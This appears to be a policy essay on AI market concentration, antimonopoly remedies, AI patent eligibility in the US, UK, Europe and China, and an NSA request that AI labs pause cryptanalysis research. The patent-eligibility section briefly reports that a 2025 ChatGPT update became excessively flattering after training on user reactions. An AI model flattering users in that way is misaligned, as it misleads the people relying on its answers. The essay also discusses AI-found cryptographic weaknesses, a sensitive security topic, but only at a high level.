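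An invented example shows how the main rules would work. A company sells access to its AI model and also sells a legal research app built on it. A start-up sells a competing app that uses the same model. Customers pay $10 a month for either app. Each month, running the model costs the company $2 per customer, and each app has other costs of $4 per customer. The company charges the start-up $7 per customer for access. The start-up therefore loses $1 a month on every customer, while the company makes $4 on each customer of its own app.

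A non-discrimination duty would require the company to charge its own app the same $7. Congress imposed similar duties on railways in 1887, after the railways had given favoured shippers secret discounts. But in the example, the duty would change only the company's internal accounts. The app division would report a $1 loss and the model division a $5 profit, so the company would still make $4 and the start-up would still lose money.

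Structural separation would forbid the company from owning both the model business and the app business. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival's. An independent app company could not survive on an accounting loss, so the model company would have to cut its price to $6 or lose all its customers. At $6, both apps could break even. But customers would still pay $10, because the model company has no competitor.

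Lowering the price requires either rate regulation or public provision. A regulator could cap the charge for access at $3, and competition between the apps would push their price towards $7. But the regulator would need to know the model's cost, which changes every few months. A public option avoids part of this problem, because a state-owned model sold at cost would limit what a private company could charge. One role of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company created in 1933, was to provide a benchmark for electricity prices. Switzerland's public universities released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. But a public model restrains prices only if customers consider it good enough to switch to.

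Narechania and Sitaraman also propose interoperability rules. In AI, these could give apps a standard way to connect to any model and let customers take their data when they leave. A similar rule could require a dominant developer to license its patented methods to everyone on the same terms.

Separation would change today's industry the most, because Google makes chips, rents out computing power, develops models, sells apps and owns part of Anthropic. It would also do the most harm of any of the rules if it proved to be a mistake, because cloud companies have paid for much of frontier AI, and a developer that could not take their money might have trouble replacing it.

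Critics who favour free markets can point out that the commission enforcing the railway rules gained power over trucking in 1935 and for decades kept new hauliers out and rates up, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1980. They can also point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm that, as Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. But DeepSeek competes in models and does not reduce any company's control over chips or cloud computing. For that reason, Sitaraman and Narechania consider open-source AI an imperfect substitute for other competition.

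The antimonopoly rules also conflict with the safety case for having few developers. Cheap access on equal terms brings in more developers, which is what Bostrom feared. A strict non-discrimination duty might also have barred Anthropic from giving partners early access to a model that finds software flaws. A safety exception would solve this, but it would give companies a reason to call every refusal of access a safety decision.

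### How patent law already serves the state

Governments have some control over inventions through patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained.

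In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device developed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested the order. The government withdrew it within months, after universities and newspapers protested. The NSA later asked cryptographers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication.

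Secrecy orders apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent. A developer that keeps its training method as a trade secret sends the patent office nothing to review. If governments stopped granting AI patents, they would therefore lose a minor means of control and learn less about what companies had invented.

A second federal law lets the US government use any patented invention without permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't get an injunction. The law also protects contractors working for the government with its consent. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to bypass Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

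A patent would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon or its contractors had wanted to use a method Anthropic had patented, the company could only have asked for money. Its bargaining power came from holding the model weights, which patent law does not oblige anyone to hand over.

### Atomic energy without patents

During the Second World War the US government secretly prepared roughly 2,000 patent applications on the atomic bomb, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, partly so that no private party could claim the technology first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then barred new patents on atomic weapons and on methods of producing the material they need. It also revoked existing patents of both kinds and compensated their owners.

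The government owned the nuclear material, so no open market followed. The act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen working alone. With control this complete, patents would have added almost nothing.

Congress relaxed the system in 1954. It let private companies own reactors under licence and let inventors patent more kinds of civilian nuclear technology, though the government could order compulsory licences for important patents. Patents and private competition returned together because Congress decided to allow both, so the timing doesn't show that patents caused the competition. The episode does show that abolishing patents opens a field only if nothing else keeps people out. If a government required a licence for every large training run, it could abolish AI patents and still admit no new developers.

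Atomic secrecy also shows that a state can control materials more easily than information. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, mainly because the material is so hard to make. A mathematical discovery that fits in a few pages has no such bottleneck.

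### The NSA and AI codebreaking

On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, adds Google and dates Anthropic's pause to October. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see important codebreaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

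In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new US encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and they did not mention a pause.

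There is a good case for the NSA's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Internet users can't change their encryption quickly, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish replacing their own. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has reason to resent delay, said that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds.

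The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slower research. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. A pause in the United States wouldn't stop adversaries from finding weaknesses, but it would delay defenders in learning of them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her objection doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement. A Reuters source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

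Goldwasser's distinction seems right where a flaw has a remedy, as this one does, because finding the flaw early gives people time to move to another method. The distinction works less well for biological weapons, because discovering how to make a more dangerous virus does not produce a vaccine.

### Many eyes and a single controller

Programmers have long argued that errors are easier to find when many people can look for them, and Konwinski makes a similar argument for AI. A result from July 2026 supports this argument. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system used. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check such an attack by running the code. He adds that subtler results, such as Anthropic's faster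 attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, are much harder to verify and often need human experts.

Openness helps most when checking takes little effort and someone does it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source software that secured much of the web, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

The other free-market reply is that the controller may misuse its power, and the NSA has a conflict of interest in guarding encryption flaws because it also exploits them. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. After the agency's attack code leaked, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. If the agency had the right to see AI codebreaking results first, it would learn of more such flaws and have the same temptation to keep them secret. In December 2026, however,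 it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after reviews in which the NSA played a larger part than the public knew. He approves, although he likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. A patent secrecy order has more safeguards than this informal control. The inventor can appeal and claim compensation, the agency has to renew the order every year, and the public can find out how many orders are in force. A developer that agrees to a private request has none of these protections, and its customers may never learn of the request.

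## Whether AI development concentrates without patents

Abolishing patents on atomic weapons did not open the field to newcomers, because the government still owned the nuclear material. Similarly, limiting AI patents would change little if hardly anyone could afford to build a frontier model. The case for limits therefore depends partly on how concentrated the industry would become without patents.

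### Why one supplier can be cheapest

A developer pays once to train a model, however many customers it has, and then pays a small amount each time somebody uses it. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the number of units sold and *c* the running cost per unit, the average cost is *F*/*q* + *c*. With a fixed cost of $1 billion and a running cost of $1 a unit, the average cost is $11 for a company that sells 100 million units and $2 for one that sells a billion.

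Suppose an established company and a newcomer have equally good models, and each has fixed costs of $1 billion a year plus $1 per unit. Customers buy a billion units a year at $3 each. If the newcomer wins a tenth of the sales, it loses $800 million a year while the established company makes $800 million. If they split the market evenly, both break even, but together they spend $3 billion on what one company could have supplied for $2 billion. This market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several, and a firm can dominate it without a patent.

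The newcomer's prospects get worse if there is a price war. Two companies with interchangeable products have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1, and at that price neither recovers its billion dollars. A newcomer that foresees this may never enter the market.

Prices seemed to be near that level when Korinek and Vipra surveyed the market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of everything else. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

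These facts support both sides of the argument. They show strong competition, but companies that can't recover their fixed costs eventually have to sell to a richer owner or give up.

### Data, talent and customers

Korinek and Vipra expected the market to become more concentrated despite the competition they saw. One model can translate, write software and answer customers' questions, so every new use spreads the cost of training further. The main inputs (computing power, data and skilled researchers) are also scarce, and a company with plenty of one can more easily get the others. For example, researchers like to work where there is enough computing power to run large experiments.

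They worried in particular that the market could tip, which means that a small lead in users attracts more users until one product has nearly all of them. This could happen if people's use of a model produced data that improved the model and so attracted more people. They also worried about vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. A company that owns data centres, a model and a popular app can give its own model cheap computing power and a ready supply of customers.

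In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that either patents or secrecy will keep new companies out for long, but they still expect a highly concentrated market. They base this expectation on a 1986 article by the economist David Teece about why inventors so often lose out to other firms. Teece found that the profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets, which are the other things a business needs to sell the invention.

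Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI invented it in the early 1970s and held patents on it. But hospitals needed training and servicing from a supplier they trusted, and General Electric was much better at providing this. EMI lost its lead within a few years and later left the business, though it continued to collect royalties.

Azoulay and his colleagues list six complementary assets for AI:

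- computing power
- the ability to run a model for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- the tests by which people compare models
- large stocks of data that are not public
- the data that users generate

They expect the companies that control these assets to push newcomers into building apps on other companies' models, much as independent developers write apps for Apple's and Google's phones. They point out that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop quite well but gained little from it.

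If they are right, limiting patents would remove a barrier that would have failed anyway. But writing safety procedures and taking the standard tests, two items on their list, have proved fairly easy for new developers. Computing power is still very hard to obtain, so their argument now depends mostly on that.

### The case against a natural monopoly

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the whole prediction in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They start from the fact that a high fixed cost can create a natural monopoly only if it is high compared with the size of the market.

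The average-cost formula shows why. If customers want 100 billion units instead of one billion and the fixed cost is still $1 billion, a newcomer with a tenth of the market has an average cost of $1.10, compared with about $1.01 for its rival. A slightly better product could easily make up for the nine-cent difference. Goldstein and Salib think demand for AI is similarly large relative to fixed costs. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion, at a time when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in annual revenue.

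But developers choose how much to spend on training, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. The economist John Sutton found in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when spending more makes the product better, a growing market may lead to bigger budgets instead of more companies. If the leader in the example responds to the larger market by raising its training budget to $100 billion, and the newcomer has to match it, the newcomer's average cost is back at $11.

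Goldstein and Salib answer that a newcomer content to be about six months behind can build a model much more cheaply and take away the leader's customers by charging less. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had cost. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy what DeepSeek worked out.

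They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They write that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the 19th century, the railways would not have had much of a monopoly.

If the cost of training a given model halves every eight months, a follower six months behind would still pay about $595 million to train a model that cost the leader $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib also cite Epoch's estimate that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. If both trends continued, a follower that stayed six months behind would always pay about 35% of what the leader was paying at the time. It could keep up on these terms, but its bill would double every eight months along with the leader's.

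Followers can do better than this because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have a loss only 12% higher. Few customers would pay ten times as much for the better model to write a routine email, but some would to find a flaw in a bank's software.

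Distillation also helps followers, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of relying on it. To the extent that followers depend on distillation, they can keep up only while the leaders sell access to their best models. The leaders have begun to restrict access to some of these models.

Goldstein and Salib are more convincing when they argue that user data now matters less. Until late 2024, they write, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a hard problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answer. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good practice problems, which a company can do without a billion users. Too much training on users' reactions can also make a model worse, as OpenAI discovered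 in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical trades, such as electrical work, by guiding people through them.

History also supports their view. Google invented the transformer in 2017 and had more money and computing power than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Customers also like different models for different jobs, and some pay for two or three. Prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (pieces of words), then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

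The most important limit to Goldstein and Salib's argument is their choice to consider only the market for models. They leave out chips, cloud computing and the advantages of owning several stages of production. They agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models, but take no view on whether this will last. Azoulay and colleagues could accept nearly all of the essay's claims about models and still expect the owners of the data centres to end up in control.

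Price competition might also do little to disperse power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Competition is so fierce that each company keeps only 1% of its $10 trillion annual revenue as profit. Goldstein and Salib count this as a success for competition, and customers would benefit. But the four companies would be doing a large part of the world's work, and even Goldstein and Salib call them immensely powerful, so thin profit margins would only mildly reassure someone who worries about capture.

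### How far open-weight models trail

If followers catch up within about six months, that should be visible in open-weight models. In early December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far these models trail closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

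| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The delay grows after each release until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, scoring 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an Epoch estimate of four months. Mozilla supports open-source software, but its estimate of the gap is larger than Raschka's for Kimi.

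So Goldstein and Salib were right about the delay, and a little pessimistic for the best open-weight models. The gap has lasted more than two years without clearly widening, although the leaders' spending has risen enormously over that time.

The true gap is probably longer, because Raschka could compare only publicly available models, and he notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every test belongs to a particular period, so a fixed set of tests is poorly suited to comparing models over several years. Raschka chose an index designed for such comparisons, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

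Cloutier and colleagues also weaken the DeepSeek example, because they think nobody used R1, DeepSeek's well-known model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the models of summer 2026 are different, and that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, both Chinese, can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing twice as much text a day as OpenAI had sold through its developer service at the end of March.

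Azoulay and colleagues expected open models to depend on a "rogue" giant, a large company that gave its models away to hurt its rivals. They had Meta in mind and doubted, correctly, that it would continue. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases, and the last one from Meta is Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Of the 11 later models on the list, ten are Chinese and the other is from OpenAI. Amazon, which released Ergo in December 2026, has a reason to give models away, since customers need computers to run them and Amazon rents those out.

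Most of the competition that restrains the leading American companies therefore comes from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their model weights whenever they or their government chose. Changing American patent law would have little effect on that decision.

### Spending, falling shares and a possible bust

The cost of staying at the front is clearest in the accounts of the companies that build the data centres. West (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first three months of the year, 71% more than a year earlier. By October they planned to spend as much as $740 billion in the whole of 2026, going by the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). West also cited Morgan Stanley analysts, who expected large technology companies to spend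 nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half of that in cash. The companies would have to borrow much of the rest or raise it from investors.

American railways grew in a similar way. According to Fortune (2026), railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at its peak in the early 1870s took up nearly 5% of the country's economic output. The four technology companies plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2%, some of it abroad. Until recently, investors thought AI was safer than the railways because companies like Microsoft could pay for most of the building out of their profits. That is less true now. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has left Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spending more cash than they bring in.

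Investors lost some of their confidence in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). This is a sharp fall but not yet a bust, and the big companies are still building.

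Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the US communications regulator under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railways could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined bankrupt railways into a few large systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track. American merger law might make such consolidation easier, because it can allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise close, provided there is no other suitable buyer.

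Today's leading developers could be among the companies absorbed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to buy computing power worth more than ten times their annual revenue. If that revenue stopped growing, they would struggle to pay. Companies that sell computing power would be in a better position. The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford to lose money for a while and profit from demand for cloud services whichever developer does best.

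A crash can also help newcomers. When telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, they left behind fibre-optic cable that later carried cheap internet traffic. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from CITP, a Princeton research centre, argues that a repeat is doubtful because the owners of AI infrastructure are better placed to keep the gains. It suggests, however, that open-weight models could serve the same purpose as the abandoned cable. A model that people have already downloaded would still work if its maker went bankrupt, but somebody would have to pay to develop the next one.

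Patents could worsen the concentration after a bust. In 2011, after the Canadian telecoms company Nortel went bankrupt, a group including Apple and Microsoft bought about 6,000 of its patents and patent applications for $4.5 billion. Two years later, the group's new patent company sued Google and several makers of Android phones. The frontier developers own few patents at present, so a sale of theirs would matter less, but many of the companies around them own more.

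### What patents could add in four possible markets

Much of this dispute depends on how much money it takes to build a competitive model and whether customers come to treat models as interchangeable, both of which are uncertain. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines these two questions into four scenarios. Gahntz, who advises the Economic Democracy Fund, says little about patents in his summary, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each market would work.

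| Scenario | Cost of entry | Are models interchangeable? | Who does well | What patents could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Low | Yes | App developers | The main barrier, if rivals cannot avoid them |
| Brent Crude AI | High | Yes | Owners of computing infrastructure | An edge for whoever patents a cheaper way to run models |
| Specialized Frontiers | Low | No | Companies with special data and industry ties | Protection for each specialist, including small ones |
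| Big AI | High | No | Frontier developers and large technology companies | Very little |

Patents matter most in Generic AI, where everything else about the market favours newcomers. Suppose a patent owner charges every other developer 50 cents a unit. If the fixed cost is $1 billion, the fee raises the average cost of a newcomer selling 100 million units from $11 to $11.50, or by less than 5%. If the fixed cost has fallen to $10 million, the fee raises that average from $1.10 to $1.60, or by about 45%. The owner pays no fee, so it has an advantage that newcomers can't remove by growing. Gahntz compares this market to medicines whose patents have expired, but the comparison fails if the patents on essential methods are still in force.

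In Brent Crude AI, named after a type of crude oil, models are much alike but only very large companies can make them. Customers would choose mainly on price, so a patented way of cutting the running cost from $1 to 90 cents could win a lot of business. Limiting patents would spread such savings among these companies but would not enable anyone else to enter the market. The companies might share the savings anyway by licensing their patents to one another.

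In Specialized Frontiers, there are many separate frontiers, and a company might lead in one, such as medical imaging, because of its data and its links with hospitals. A patent could protect a small specialist from Google, as defenders of patents hope, but it could equally let the first specialist in a field keep out the second. Which happened more often would probably depend on how broad the patents were.

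People who fear corporate capture worry most about Big AI, the future that limits on patents would do least to prevent. A start-up that cannot raise $10 billion for computing power gains nothing from free use of a training method. Limits on patents might even hurt it, since a patent on a good idea of its own would give it something to sell.

The present market looks like a mixture of Big AI and Generic AI. At the frontier it resembles Big AI, because few companies can afford to compete and customers still pay extra for the best models. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored only slightly lower, yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Three months behind the frontier, the market is closer to Generic AI, since anyone can download a capable model and build on it. Patents are more likely to matter to companies that adapt and sell these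 open models than to Anthropic and OpenAI as they compete with each other.

Gahntz expects suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in all four scenarios. Ending patents on training methods and AI applications would not change their position, and by making AI services cheaper, it might increase demand for what they sell.

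## What can be patented in AI, and how the rules have moved

Patents could matter most to companies that adapt existing AI models to particular jobs, but US courts are especially reluctant to allow patents on that kind of work. The US patent office has become more welcoming to AI inventions since 2025, and has made it harder to challenge the patents it grants.

### The two steps of *Alice*

US law lets people patent any "new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". The courts make exceptions, such as for abstract ideas, so that no one can own the basic tools of research. In *Alice* (2014), a case about using a computer as a middleman in financial trades, the Supreme Court applied these exceptions in two steps.

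A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an exception, such as an abstract idea. If it isn't, the claim is eligible. If it is, the judge asks whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into something more specific. Alice's claims failed at both steps because settling trades through a middleman was an old idea, and using a computer for ordinary bookkeeping added no inventive concept.

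The court did not define an abstract idea. Borella and DeGroft (2026), who survey appeals over eligibility each year, call the test "so malleable that decision-makers could reach nearly any result". The test is especially awkward for AI, since a neural network does nothing but calculate. Inventors usually get around this by relying on *Enfish* (2016), a case about a new way of organising a database. In that case the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that software is not abstract if it improves how the computer itself works.

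### *Recentive* and ordinary machine learning

Recentive Analytics owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes a broadcaster's channels should show in each region. The trial judge dismissed its suit against Fox at the outset, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in April 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, this was the first time the court had applied the *Alice* test to machine learning patents.

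Recentive argued that its models were not generic, because it trained them for the task and updated the schedules with live data. Sterne Kessler's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* quotes the court's reply that such repeated training is "incident to the very nature of machine learning". The court also held that doing a human job faster does not make a method eligible. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* notes that Recentive conceded its patents did not claim a specific way of improving the algorithm. Patents that do may still be eligible, because the court ruled out only those that apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data without disclosing any improvement to the model.

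Recentive complained that the court had confused eligibility with novelty and obviousness. The complaint has some merit, because the obviousness test already covers whether a skilled person would have thought of using a known technique on a new problem. The main practical difference is that proving obviousness usually costs more, since it requires evidence about earlier work and an expert to explain it, whereas Fox won before either side had to produce any evidence. A quick decision protects defendants from expensive lawsuits over weak patents, but an inventor who found a surprising use for a standard model may never get to present evidence that it was surprising.

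That happened to Dental Monitoring, which had patents on using a "deep learning device" to check from photographs how well an orthodontic aligner fits. It sued Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign, and argued that deep learning was not conventionally used in orthodontics when it got the patents. Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit found this irrelevant. The patents described the device as any of several well-known neural networks, and training one on more than a thousand images of teeth did not make it special. The July 2026 decision is not binding in later cases, but it suggests that being the first to use AI for a job is not enough to make it patentable.

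Large companies have benefited from this strictness. In February 2026 the same court upheld a ruling that invalidated a machine learning patent from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a university in New York State. Rensselaer had sued Amazon in 2018 over its Echo speakers (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit*, 2026). Google won a similar ruling over internet advertising patents that September (Esfandiari, *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents*, 2026). But in July 2026 the court revived part of a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*, 2026).

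### *Desjardins* and a better way to train

*Ex parte Desjardins* concerns a patent application that Google filed in January 2019. A model that learns a second task often loses its ability to do the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Google's method estimates how important each parameter is to the first task and lets the important ones change only a little while the model learns the second.

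In a simplified version, suppose a parameter has the value 0 after the first task, and the second task alone would work best with a value of 1. Training then minimises (*x* − 1)² + *wx*², where *x* is the parameter's new value and *w* is its importance to the first task. The minimum is at *x* = 1/(1 + *w*). A parameter with an importance of 0 moves all the way to 1, while one with an importance of 9 moves only to 0.1, so the model keeps most of what it learned first.

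The examiner rejected Google's application as obvious. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's tribunal, agreed in March 2025. It also found, on its own initiative, that the method was an abstract mathematical algorithm. In July it refused to reconsider, citing *Recentive*.

John Squires became director of the patent office on September 18. Eight days later he issued a decision for a special review panel that threw out the Board's eligibility rejection. The panel accepted that the claim contained a mathematical calculation, but found that the method improved how the model worked. It also credited the benefits Google described, such as using less storage. The panel left the obviousness rejection in place, as Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* explains, so the decision did not give Google a patent.

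Squires saw this as a good example of how the system should work. He wanted novelty, obviousness and proper disclosure to be the main limits on patents, and warned that excluding AI as a category "jeopardizes America's leadership in this critical emerging technology". In November the office made the decision binding on its examiners and the Board. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the examiners' manual. The application has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise the improvement, rather than just assert it, and the claim has to include the steps that produce the improvement.

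### Where the office and the court may disagree

*Recentive* and *Desjardins* are compatible on their facts, because Recentive applied ordinary machine learning to a new task, while Google's invention in *Desjardins* changed how a model learns. Inventions that fall between the two are likely to be harder to judge.

The imaginary patent on a rising threshold, which discards more of a model's weaker answers as training proceeds, is one of these. An examiner following *Desjardins* would probably find the method eligible if the application explained why it produced a better model or made training cheaper. A judge might instead see it as a way of choosing training data, and the Federal Circuit regards training on selected data as an ordinary part of machine learning. The owner would have the better argument, because the method changes the training process whatever the model is for, but could still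 lose.

The director's decisions bind only the patent office. Crouch (2026), in *Sixteen Years of §101*, writes that the Federal Circuit has consistently given the office's eligibility guidance no deference. A company could therefore obtain a patent thanks to *Desjardins* and lose it the first time it sued for infringement. Until then, the company might still collect licence fees from others that cannot afford a trial.

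The new policy quickly affected appeals within the office. Borella and DeGroft found that the Board upheld 88.3% of the eligibility rejections it considered in the first nine months of 2025, but 75.4% in the last three. In those last three months, it upheld only 48.3% of the rejections from the group that examines computer architecture and software, which handles many AI applications.

But most applicants never reach an appeal, and Crouch found that examiners were issuing eligibility rejections almost as often under Squires as before. When Andrei Iancu's office gave examiners structured guidance and training in January 2019, eligibility rejections fell immediately. Crouch concludes that examiners respond more to training than to speeches or Board decisions. His data covered only the first few months after Squires took office, so a slower change could still follow.

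### Britain, Europe and China

The United Kingdom adopted a starting point more generous to patent applicants in February 2026. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend a song, video or text likely to provoke the same emotions as one the user has chosen. British and European law exclude computer programs "as such" from patents, and the company argued that a neural network was not a program.

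The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) rejects that argument. The judges held that a neural network is a set of instructions for manipulating data, which can run on many kinds of machine. The company still won, because the court abandoned the test that English judges had used for 20 years and adopted the European Patent Office's "any hardware" approach. Under this approach, a claim that involves any physical hardware, however ordinary, counts as an invention. A neural network has to run on hardware, so the claim cleared what the court called a "very low hurdle".

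The next test is harder to pass. Before deciding whether an invention is new and not obvious, the patent office must set aside any feature that does not contribute to the invention's technical character. If officials decide that matching emotions is not technical, they will ignore that part of the claim, and what remains may be little more than a known network on a known computer. No British court had carried out this step before, so the judges sent the case back to the UK patent office, and the company still had no patent.

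The European Patent Office (EPO) has for years treated neural networks as mathematical methods. Under its guidelines, these count towards a patent only if they serve a technical purpose or are adapted to the design of particular hardware. Analysing images is a technical purpose, but most business tasks are not. In 2022 an EPO appeal board refused Mitsubishi a patent on a method for leaving out some connections in a neural network, because the company had not tied it to any technical use.

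The American court mainly asks whether the model itself has improved, while the EPO asks what the model is for. The table compares their likely answers for three kinds of claim. The EPO's answers are inferred from its guidelines and the Mitsubishi case.

| Claim | Federal Circuit | EPO |
|---|---|---|
| A standard network that schedules television programmes | Not eligible | Passes the first hurdle, but probably obvious once examiners ignore the scheduling |
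| A standard network that checks from photographs whether an aligner fits | Not eligible | Passes the first hurdle, and the image analysis counts towards a patent |
| A training method that prevents forgetting, for models of any kind | Undecided, with a good argument for eligibility | Passes the first hurdle, but the method may not count without a technical purpose |

Europe is therefore more willing than American courts to allow patents on useful applications of AI, but possibly less willing to allow them on general advances in training. A frontier developer whose method works for any model might do better in the United States, and a medical start-up might do better in Europe.

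China's patent office asks whether an invention uses technical means to solve a technical problem. Since January 2024, its guidelines have accepted AI algorithms that improve a computer's internal performance, for example by saving storage. Google's method for preventing forgetting would have a good chance under that rule, while a patent on scheduling television programmes would be harder to get.

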